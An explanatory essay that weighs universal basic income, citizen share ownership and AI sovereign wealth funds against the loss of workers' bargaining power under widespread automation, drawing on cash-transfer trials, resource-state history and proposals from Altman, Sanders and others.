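# Would UBI or AI wealth funds preserve human power, or only consumption?

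## What would people be paid, and what does cash change in their lives?

Universal basic income and AI wealth funds are proposals for giving people an income if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over most paid work. Most working-age adults now live on wages, their own or a family member's. Without wages, their income would have to come from regular cash payments from the government, shares in the companies that own the AI, or a public fund that invests in those companies and pays out the returns.

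Work also gives people power. Workers can strike or quit, and a government that depends on taxes from their pay has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and more or less willing to work. A monthly payment would replace the wages, but it is much less clear what, if anything, would replace the power to withhold their work. Each scheme should therefore be judged by what people can buy, what they can choose in their own lives (which job to take, where to live, whether to go back to school), and what citizens together can make governments and companies do.

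Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the government to every person, with no work requirement and no reduction for people who earn or own more. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds assets such as company shares and spends or distributes the returns. Alaska's, built on oil money, pays residents a yearly dividend. Universal basic capital gives each person assets of their own, such as shares, instead of only cash. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. If a country earns $100 and $60 of it goes to pay, its labor share is 60 percent. Leverage is the ability to make a government or company change course by withholding something it needs, such as work, taxes, votes or consent.

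### From a flat payment to a slice of the companies

Andrew Yang, an American entrepreneur who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, proposed the best-known UBI plan designed as a response to automation. He argued that automation had already destroyed about four million manufacturing jobs, and that truck drivers, cashiers and call-center workers would be next to lose theirs. His "Freedom Dividend" would have paid every American adult $1,000 a month. A new 10 percent value-added tax, a tax on consumption that businesses collect at each stage of production, would have raised much of the money. People on certain welfare programs would have had to choose between those benefits and the dividend. The plan offered only cash, with no stake in the companies doing the automating.

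In 2021 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed handing out part of the companies too. The essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", is named after the observation that for decades computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) forecast that AI would make almost everything cheaper in a similar way. Labor is a large cost at many stages of production, so prices fall when machines do the work. In Altman's example, robots use solar power and materials dug up on site to build a house on land you already own. The house then costs about as much as renting the robots, which are cheap to rent if other robots built them. Altman asks readers to imagine the prices of housing, food, education and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a $320 grocery bill would fall to $10 in ten years.

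Altman expected the same machines to push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero. He wrote that "even more power will shift from labor to capital", meaning to the people who own companies and land, and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. Although his concern was partly about power, his remedy mostly addresses wealth. He proposed taxing companies and land instead of relying on income tax, which falls heavily on work.

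The American Equity Fund would collect two taxes every year. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, most simply by issuing new ones, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would get a yearly distribution of dollars and shares. Altman preferred collecting shares to taxing profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore, and because everyone who owns a share wants its price to rise. The full rate would apply only once the economy had grown by 50 percent after the law passed.

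Altman estimated that a decade later each of 250 million American adults would get about $13,500 a year. The essay has the ingredients and the answer but not the working, which goes like this:

| | Companies | Private land |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion |
| After doubling over ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion |
| After a 15% fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion |
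| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion |
| Per adult | $8,500 | $5,100 |

That adds up to $13,600, a little more than Yang's $12,000. The estimate is slightly high, since the $50 trillion covers all US companies and the tax would hit only the larger ones. Altman thought faster growth could push the payment much higher, and that falling prices would make the money buy more in any case. But he expected land to roughly double in price while other things got cheaper, so renters might benefit much less than people who already own land.

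The split in the bottom row matters more than the total, because well over half of the payment would arrive as shares. Suppose citizens never sold any. Each year a company hands over 2.5 percent of itself, and everyone who already held shares, earlier recipients included, keeps 97.5 percent of their previous slice. After n years citizens would own 1 − 0.975^n of each company. That is about 22 percent after 10 years and half after about 27. The other owners could still do well. A company that doubles in value over ten years grows about 7 percent a year, so a shareholder who gives up 2.5 percent annually still gains about 4.5 percent. (This is why Altman insisted that the tax stay well below the average growth rate.)

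But citizens who never sold would have to live on $5,100 a year plus dividends. Altman would forbid people to sell or borrow against future distributions, but let them use what they had already received as they liked. Someone with no wage would probably sell most of the shares to pay the rent, and the shares would gradually return to people with money to spare. The 22 percent is therefore a maximum, and the people who most needed the payment would be the first to fall below it.

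Altman never says whether the shares would carry votes, which is a large gap in a plan meant to make everyone an owner. Without votes, citizens could own half of a company and have no say in who runs it. Altman does worry that voters might keep voting themselves more money, and proposes a constitutional amendment to fix the range within which the tax could move. The amendment would protect investors from tax increases beyond that range. If the range had a floor above zero, it would also protect the payment from a government that wanted to abolish it.

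### What the tax economist said

William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, discussed the plan with Altman at a seminar held by GovAI, an AI governance research organization (*Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, 2022). Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner and agreed that the income tax had come to fall more and more on labor. But he thought a wealth tax would be hard to run. If the government taxes only companies and land, people move money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. If it taxes those as well, officials have to value things every year that nobody is trading.

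Altman replied that yachts don't compound. Anyone can look up a company's share price, and Altman was willing to accept some unfairness in how art and boats are treated to get a tax that is easy to collect. Altman had a weaker answer on companies fleeing abroad. The essay suggests a test based on how much of a company's revenue comes from America. When an audience member asked how this would work, Altman pointed to the revenue figures that companies already report by region, and hoped for a single worldwide rate but conceded that this was probably unrealistic. Gale was more confident than Altman on this point, because the US already taxes foreign corporations on their American income.

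Gale preferred something closer to Yang's plan. Gale said a value-added tax combined with a UBI can be more progressive than the income tax, because rich households pay more in tax on their spending than they get back and poor households pay less. Gale also doubted Altman's forecast that everything would get cheaper as fast as computer chips have. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, and health care and teaching also depend on human contact.

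Gale thought that giving people shares instead of the same value in cash would make little difference at first, though people are more likely to save shares, so over ten or twenty years many families that now own nothing could build up some wealth. Altman argued that shares would change people's attitudes. Someone given $3,000 may resent Amazon's founder when the company's stock rises, while someone given a share of Amazon is pleased. That may well be true, but being pleased about a share price does not let people change what Amazon does. Another participant raised roughly this point, asking why one should spread ownership rather than let citizens make the decisions. Altman answered that both were needed, but the essay had supplied a design only for spreading ownership.

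Altman has since moved further from plain cash. On a podcast in May 2024, he suggested "universal basic compute", which would give everybody a slice of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model to use, resell or donate to cancer research (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*). In an interview on April 30, 2026, he said he no longer believed in UBI as strongly and wanted people to share in the gains when AI upsets the balance between labor and capital (Asia Business Daily, *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*). Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes his alternative as "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". OpenAI's 2026 plan for a national public wealth fund also moves toward collective ownership (Fortune, 2026).

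A slice of a model's computing power is worth something only while its operator keeps the model running and lets people use it, whereas a shareholder can sell company shares without the company's approval. Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind would replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations. Altman also seems to worry about concentration, since Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI...*, reported in August that he was afraid of a small group ending up in charge of the technology.

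### What happened when researchers gave people cash

Altman also backed the most detailed American trial of unconditional cash. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through the research organization OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Altman was interested because he expected that people who lose their work to AI might need some kind of basic income.

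Two nonprofits in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 and had low or modest incomes. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment added about 40 percent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) combined surveys with government earnings records and time diaries on a phone app.

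Recipients' employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower than the control group's. They also worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. The 4.1-point figure is the researchers' preferred combination of survey data, which alone show a drop of 2.3 points, and payroll records, which alone show a drop of 6.6. Excluding the transfer, recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than they otherwise would have, and household earnings fell by about 28 cents for every dollar the nonprofits paid out. Most of the freed time went to leisure.

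Recipients reported spending $284 a month more than the control group, with the largest increase in everyday goods and services. That is only about 30 percent of the extra money, and Vivalt and colleagues think it is too low. Recipients saved very little, so if 28 cents of each dollar replaced lost earnings, about 70 cents should have gone to spending. People tend to forget purchases when they answer surveys, which may explain the gap. Life satisfaction rose in the first year but returned to the control group's level by the second.

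The cash widened recipients' personal choices, but it raised their hopes more. In OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) on agency, recipients were 6 percentage points more likely to plan further education by the end of the study, and 3.3 points more likely to have taken some education or job training in the final year. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on degrees. More recipients had an idea for a business, but the average recipient was not significantly more likely to start one. Slightly more recipients moved to a different local labor market. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on attitudes toward work reports a 2 percent rise in an index of how much recipients value work, along with more support for work requirements in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

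The trial includes one small test of bargaining power. A person with $1,000 a month coming in can turn down a bad job, and one recipient in OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* said it was possible "for once to be picky". Recipients valued that freedom and held out longer, with the average spell out of work lasting 0.8 months more than the control group's 7.8. But they didn't get measurably better pay or jobs by waiting. Their hourly wages were if anything a few cents lower, the data rule out an average gain of more than 58 cents an hour, and an index of 35 measures of job quality didn't change.

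The cash had even less effect on politics. A companion paper led by David Broockman, *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024), found no effect on political participation, and the researchers could rule out an effect as large as the voting gap between richer and poorer Americans. Trust in government and support for democracy did not change. Recipients did view their state's governor slightly more favorably, probably because they were in a better mood, since the governor had nothing to do with the money.

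How far this applies to a government UBI is uncertain. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on political attitudes point out that the gift came from nonprofits, and that people may react politically to money only when they can credit or blame a government for it. Even so, Geys and Sørensen found that winning the lottery in Norway shortly before an election raised a person's chance of voting by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. That is a small increase in turnout, and it does not affect whether a government has to listen to voters.

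Other trials found different effects on work than OpenResearch did, mostly because they were designed differently. Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and let them keep the money if they found a job. In the second year, they worked about six days more than the comparison group, although a change to unemployment benefits midway through the trial makes the comparison less reliable. Recipients, who in this trial were paid by the state, also reported more trust in other people and in public institutions. Fewer than a third of them answered that survey, so it is weak evidence at best of a difference from the American result.

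In Barcelona, by contrast, *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* (Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos, 2025) found that recipients were 22 percent less likely to work after two years. The payment shrank as a family earned more, which acts like an extra tax on taking a job, and employment fell less where the payment shrank more slowly. A true UBI would not shrink as earnings rose, but it could still affect employment. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of a German trial, shows that a basic income can either raise or lower employment in models of how people search for jobs.

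In the widest review of American trials, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States?* (2026) reports an average employment increase of 0.8 percentage points across the 30 randomized pilots with published employment results. Only four of those pilots had treatment groups of 500 or more, and a plain average weights small, noisy pilots as heavily as large ones. The OpenResearch estimate therefore probably deserves more weight than the average. Under either estimate, payments of this size don't appear to make people stop working en masse.

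### Why no trial can test leverage

All these recipients lived in an economy that still needed workers. During the OpenResearch trial, pay for low-income Americans was rising quickly and employment went up in both groups. When a recipient quit, the employer had to find somebody else or do without. If an AI system can do the job for less, the employer no longer needs a person to fill it, and the same $1,000 a month gives recipients much less bargaining power when they refuse work.

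This problem comes from the method, so better data wouldn't fix it. A randomized trial compares people who get the money with people who don't, and both groups deal with the same employers and the same government. If companies stopped needing workers, or a government stopped depending on income tax, life would change for both groups at once, and the comparison wouldn't show it. A whole population holds this kind of leverage together, so a trial can't give it to 1,000 people and withhold it from 2,000 others. The charity GiveDirectly's long-running trial in Kenya comes somewhat closer to measuring population-wide effects. It pays every adult in entire villages, some of them for twelve years, and can detect changes in local prices and businesses, but the Kenyan state and Kenyan employers still needed people as much as before.

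The trials also don't test the political contest over how much people are paid. OpenResearch's recipients were promised three years of payments and had no reason to organize to defend them. People living on a national UBI would have to defend its size at every budget, possibly without being able to threaten to withhold work or taxes. Evidence on how they would fare has to come from whole countries, and the closest cases are states that live on oil or another resource and depend little on their citizens' work.

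## Why might payments fail to protect people once their work is not needed?

Oil states matter here because of a larger argument about why governments and companies treat ordinary people as well as they do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument most fully. It describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without a sudden takeover or an AI rebellion. This happens as companies and governments keep picking the cheaper or more capable option, until they mostly choose AI over people.

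### Why institutions serve people now

People have some explicit control over large institutions through voting, boycotting companies, and choosing between products. They also have influence that they rarely notice, because institutions can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and pay for labor has stayed near 60 percent of it for over a century, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. You can buy a coffee because many strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and you have the money because somebody pays you for your own work.

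States depend on people for labor, taxes and soldiers. A government that wants a productive economy and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and they may stand aside while someone overthrows a government that harms the communities they come from.

AI could remove, one at a time, the reasons companies and governments need people. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, and governments automate offices and armies to keep up with rival states. As more tax revenue comes from AI profits, a government loses less by neglecting its people's health and education.

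The explicit controls then weaken too. Consumers with a smaller share of the money have less effect on what companies produce, and strikes fail because employers have a substitute for workers. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass and what existing laws mean, and police with good enough surveillance can stop a protest before it grows. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice, they may be unable to use the government to stop this, because companies enriched by automation can spend their money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A loss of influence in the economy thus spreads to politics and culture.

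A made-up example shows how much the source of a government's revenue could matter. Two governments each collect $1 trillion a year, but taxes on wages supply 80 percent of it in the first country and 5 percent in the second.

| Illustrative figures | Wages supply 80% | Wages supply 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | $800 billion | $50 billion |
| Loss if a tenth of workers stop for a year | $80 billion (8%) | $5 billion (0.5%) |
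| Loss if every worker stops for a year | $800 billion (80%) | $50 billion (5%) |

A general strike in the second country would cost the government less than a strike by one in ten workers in the first. The example leaves out the damage strikes do to production. A few hundred technicians who keep the data centers running might still frighten a government by striking, but they would be bargaining for themselves, and most people would not have jobs that gave them this leverage.

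### Better off, with less influence

Relative disempowerment is one of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish. In it, people's living standards stay comfortable or even rise, while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and everybody's income doubles. If people used to receive all of the income, they now receive a fifth of it, and whoever or whatever directs the other four fifths decides most of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues name a generous UBI as one way people might stay prosperous while losing economic power.

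Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop making things for human customers who account for little of the spending. Software and entertainment could be nearly free while rent and food become unaffordable. A payment fixed in dollars would then fail to cover basic needs, even if politicians never cut it. Altman forecast a mild version of this problem, in which land doubles in price while other things get cheaper.

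UBI could protect people from absolute disempowerment as long as it kept up with the price of necessities, which depends on who sets the size of the payments.

### Payments move the problem to the state

Kulveit and colleagues use redistribution as an example of a remedy that can backfire. People who pay for a government tend to demand a say in it. If the government instead taxes AI companies and sends everyone a check, people no longer get their living from the market. They rely on the government wanting to support them, just when it has lost one of its main reasons to do so, its need for their taxes. The state becomes responsible for making sure the economy serves people, and Kulveit and colleagues write that "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans".

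A legislature can also add conditions to a UBI later. If a government stopped paying anyone convicted of an offense committed at a protest, a person with no other income would think hard before joining one.

Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Government Responsiveness*, uses a bargaining model that makes the change in leverage more exact. In the model, a government wants to raise a citizen's taxes, and the citizen can accept the increase, object, or pull their money out. Objecting works only if the citizen can credibly threaten to pull their money out and the government cares about losing the revenue. The threat is credible when E > (1 − τ)Y, where E is what the citizen could make elsewhere, τ is the new tax rate, and Y is the citizen's income before tax.

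A business owner who earns $100,000 and faces a tax increase from 20 to 40 percent can credibly threaten to leave if they could take home $70,000 abroad, because staying would leave them only $60,000. At these rates, the government backs down if it values a dollar of next year's revenue at 50 cents or more today.

The same reasoning extends to someone who lives on a payment like Altman's $13,500, with no other income and no tax worth withholding. Suppose the government proposes to cut the payment to $10,000. If the recipient emigrated in protest, the government would save $10,000 a year. Neither condition holds, so the government can ignore the objection unless the recipient's vote has some influence.

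Kulveit and colleagues still list progressive taxes on AI revenue among the useful measures, with the money going to people directly and to subsidies that keep humans involved in important sectors. But they expect such limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

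### AI as the new oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion from economic history in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people provide a return on investment, usually as taxes or profits, and because people affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or threatening revolt. Software companies have offered free meals and laundry because they needed programmers, and states have built schools because educated workers pay more tax.

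Some states, known as rentier states, already live mainly on income from a resource such as oil and depend little on taxing their people. Many resource-rich countries have poorer citizens or weaker democracy than comparable countries, a tendency known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect, since building it takes enormous capital and a few companies and governments will probably control it. They suggest watching where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil.

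They expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run the wells and guard the palace, whereas AI and robots could eventually do both. Oil also runs out, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries, but AI doesn't run out and keeps improving. The argument also applies to jobs that people would always prefer a human to do. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to fund the schools. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily enough to pay for a UBI might lose out to rivals that didn't.

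Drago and Laine's own plan has three parts. The first is defensive technology against AI-enabled catastrophes, so that governments have less excuse to centralize control. The second is spreading AI tools that make people more productive and that individuals can run and adapt themselves. The third is stronger democracies, with campaign finance reform, tougher anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. They also say governments should be ready, as a precaution, to set up a public fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and pays citizens directly.

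Proponents of the oil comparison give figures that complicate it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining, and Norway, the standard exception to the resource curse, gets about 30 percent from oil. Living conditions are among the worst in the world in the first country and among the best in the second, despite their similar dependence on a resource, so something else must determine what happens to the money.

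### Why some oil states are generous

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, start from a similar puzzle among dictatorships. Between 1995 and 2014, natural resources brought Oman and Equatorial Guinea about the same income, slightly above $8,000 per person a year, and each country had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the figure went from 263 to 109. (Eibl and Hertog label the second figure infant mortality. Infants are only some of the children who die, so a like-for-like comparison would if anything widen the gap.)

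Oil money alone didn't bring schools to Oman. Sultan Said, who ruled when companies found the oil, spent 75 percent of the 1968 budget on defense and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". A leftist rebellion in the south grew into a movement to take over the whole country, and in 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Qaboos and the British both believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

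Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. In nine oil-rich countries where a mass movement had tried to seize the central government, secondary school enrollment over the next 15 years averaged about 15 percentage points higher than in a statistical comparison group. Oil-poor countries facing similar movements had no consistent improvement, probably because they couldn't afford both soldiers and schools. Nine countries is a small sample, and such movements don't arise at random. Still, together with the Omani archives, the comparison is good evidence that fear led these rulers to share the money.

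The rulers also chose what to share. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers prefer providing welfare to creating representative institutions, because oil lets them pay for welfare while keeping control of policy. Repression also increased. Omanis got schools and clinics, and more of their children survived, but they gained no power to replace the sultan.

*The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith 2013) compares a broader set of countries and finds that after major resource discoveries since 1950, incomes and education rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions got worse. This contradicts the common claim that resources make people poorer. These countries are probably a closer parallel to a society living on UBI than Equatorial Guinea is.

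Oman's welfare state also outlived the threat that produced it. The rebels had lost by 1976, yet the government has kept providing generous services, partly because withdrawing them would give opponents something to organize around. This is evidence against one of Drago and Laine's objections, that such concessions are probably unstable because a regime can always go back to repression. Their stronger objection is that a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones might never face a threat serious enough to make it offer concessions.

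Oman's history also fits a criticism of gradual scenarios in general. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios show societies sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but in Jedlička's view all of them make matters worse, and none represents people reacting against what is happening. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs may strike or organize years before it does.

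This is a fair criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do explain why they expect resistance to be difficult. The timing seems to me^

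## Would owning part of the AI industry give people more control than income?

A person who lives on a government payment has little to withhold from anybody. An owner at least has a legal claim on a company, and sometimes a vote on how it operates. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main schemes by how much control they give people over capital, which here means the companies, data centers and robots that would earn most of the income if few people worked. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any job.)

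Philanthropy gives people the least control, because rich owners choose whether to give. UBI gives them a little more, because citizens can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the companies. A sovereign wealth fund adds to that control by making the state a shareholder, so it has a say in the companies and receives dividends even if they move abroad. Universal basic capital gives people more control still, because they can vote their own shares and their dividends don't pass through a government budget.

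The scheme that offers the most control would give each citizen actual machines and a switch to shut them down. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound "cartoonish", but it would give people back something like a strike. If robots do all the work, people could stop production by turning them off, as workers used to by walking out. But one owner shutting down one rack of servers would barely inconvenience anyone. Millions would have to act together before the company moved the work to other machines or the government took away the switches.

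Owning shares lets people vote on directors and major decisions only if the shares carry voting rights. Millions of people with nonvoting shares could receive dividends but would have less influence than one state fund with a large block of votes. How much control a scheme gives people therefore depends on who votes the shares, who can stop the payments, and what recipients can do about it.

Trammell and Ho also think the usual worry about UBI may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labor employers don't value much, especially the elderly. That is a fair point, but retirees paid taxes for decades, and today's workers vote for pensions partly because they expect to need one. A population that never works again would have neither advantage.

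### A promise to share extreme profits

A company pledge is close to philanthropy, though a contract can make it firmer. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits larger than a company has ever earned. They would sign before anyone knew which company would earn them. The illustrative rates work like tax brackets, with profits measured before tax as a share of world output. If world output is roughly $120 trillion a year, a company whose profits equal 2 percent of it earns $2.4 trillion and owes this much:

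| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in the bracket | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The total is about $251 billion, or a little over 10 percent of the company's profits. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, it is about $31 each per year. Even a company earning 10 percent of world output would owe only about $265 a person. The money could do a lot of good if it went to the poorest countries, but it would replace very few people's wages.

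O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would get the money. They suggest the public might elect some of the people who distribute it, or that individuals might have the right to challenge the managers in court. Either arrangement would give recipients some say over the donations, but no votes in the company that makes them.

Companies might well sign, because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely and it could improve relations with employees, customers and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the low expected cost also makes the clause legal under American corporate law, which requires directors to look after the company's interests. But once the windfall arrived, a company that owed $251 billion a year would have a strong reason to look for a way out, and it could afford the lawyers and lobbyists to help.

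The proposal has some defenses against this. Small payments would start once the company's profits reached 0.1 percent of world output, which would create a record that it meant to be bound. Consolidated accounts would make it harder to hide profits in a subsidiary. Enforcement is weaker, because the other party to the contract is the charity that distributes the donations. The two parties can usually agree to change the contract, and a charity that depends on one donor may accept worse terms rather than sue.

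### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, which helped fund the Windfall Clause report, had already tried something similar. In 2019 it was a nonprofit that needed investors' money, so it set up a company with a limit on what they could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, in a restructuring it negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Later sales of new shares can dilute the foundation's stake.

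Whether the nonprofit lost money by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The nonprofit now shares in every dollar of profit, whereas under the caps it would have waited until investors had received their maximum. If the caps added up to $1 trillion, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit more once total returns passed about $1.35 trillion. With returns of $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under those caps, compared with $2.6 trillion from a 26 percent stake (before any extra shares). OpenAI had created the caps for extreme returns like these, so it gave up their main benefit by removing them.

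The foundation kept formal control. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and one of its committees can halt a model's release on safety grounds. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, and the public elects none of them. The outsiders with the most leverage were the two attorneys general, because charity law gave them a say over the nonprofit's assets. A company could probably rewrite a pledge more easily if no outsider had the power to enforce it.

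### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly check. For decades, a formula set the amount based on the fund's average earnings over five years. The state constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal.

Alaska's dividend checks aren't protected from budget cuts. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money the legislature had set aside for dividends, so each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017. The dividend needs an appropriation every year, so it competes with schools and police for money, and the governor can cut it like anything else in the budget.

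In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised bigger dividends from the state's Permanent Fund, but the legislature mostly didn't go along. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, although the fund had not lost anywhere near two-thirds of its value. Alaskans' income from the fund is therefore insecure even though its capital is secure. Residents don't vote the fund's shares either, because trustees appointed by the governor oversee the investments. Still, no governor or legislature has ever abolished the dividend, which suggests that a payment to everyone is hard to abolish even when it is easy to cut.

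Norway's much larger fund pays for public services instead of personal checks. The government invests its oil revenue entirely abroad. Under a 2001 guideline, it should spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which it first estimated at 4 percent and later lowered to 3. On a fund worth roughly $2 trillion, 3 percent is $60 billion a year, or about $10,700 per Norwegian. Parliament can spend more in a crisis, and did during the pandemic.

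Norway's central bank manages the country's wealth fund and votes its shares, but the fund may not hold more than 10 percent of any company's voting shares. This limit stops it from running companies. (The state does control its main oil company, Equinor, through a separate 67 percent stake.) A country that lives partly on companies' profits also has a reason to overlook what they do. The fund refuses to own some companies on ethical grounds, but in November 2025 parliament paused new exclusions while it reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies.

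Norway also had strong institutions long before it had oil money. It adopted its constitution in 1814, had parliamentary government from 1884, and gave all adults the vote by 1913. Oil companies found the first big field in 1969, and the government first paid into the fund in 1996. The fund's success is therefore good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall, but it gives little reason to think a fund can keep a country democratic. Most Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so they have kept the leverage over their government that people in a rentier state lack.

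An AI fund would be riskier than Norway's or Alaska's. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries that pay for such funds. Oil companies have to drill where the oil is, but an AI company can build its next data center in another country. An AI fund would also own large stakes in a few companies, whose share prices could fall by half in a bad year, while Norway's fund owns small stakes in thousands.

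Concentrating the fund in AI companies does have one advantage. If those companies start earning the money that workers used to earn, the fund grows just when people need it. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund shrinks, but more people still have jobs. A diversified fund would be safer but would insure people less well against losing their wages to AI.

### Five percent or fifty

In 2026 the American debate moved from essays to actual proposals. Fortune reported that Altman had privately pitched a government stake to Trump administration officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in June. OpenAI proposes handing over shares to start a Public Wealth Fund that would pay citizens directly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

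By early July, the discussions were about a 5 percent stake in OpenAI and similar stakes in other AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the conversations as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. One possibility was to put the shares in Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. That would be a form of universal basic capital, but the accounts hold index funds, whose managers, rather than the account holders, normally vote the shares.

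Sanders's bill would give the public a half stake in the AI companies it covers. His office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A 5 percent stake would pay far less. The estimate implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total, of which OpenAI, by private investors' valuation, accounts for more than $850 billion.

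| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person at a 5% payout |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.5 billion | About $6 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | About $100 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | About $1,030 |

The bill would tax companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI models, data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics. A company would pay by giving the fund as many new shares as it already had, which would halve every existing owner's stake. It would have to do this for each class of share, so if a founder controls a company through shares with extra votes, the fund would receive just as many of those shares.

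A commission of seven people would then vote the public's half and elect as many directors to each board as those votes allowed. With half the votes, it could block almost any shareholder decision, and it could win one with a few more votes from other shareholders. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its directors could put these goals ahead of profit. It would also have to publish its votes at least quarterly. The commission would have far more control over companies than Norway's fund does.

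For recipients, the bill is much closer to Alaska's fund. Congress would have to appropriate the payout, up to 5 percent of the fund's value, or $350 billion a year for a $7 trillion fund. Congress could also spend the money on health care, housing or education instead of checks. The payout couldn't require the fund to sell shares, and fast-growing AI companies tend to reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends. Unless the commission chose to sell shares or pressed the companies to pay dividends, the fund might not have the cash for a $1,000 check. A citizen who disliked a cut in the payout, or the way the commission voted, could only vote for different politicians.

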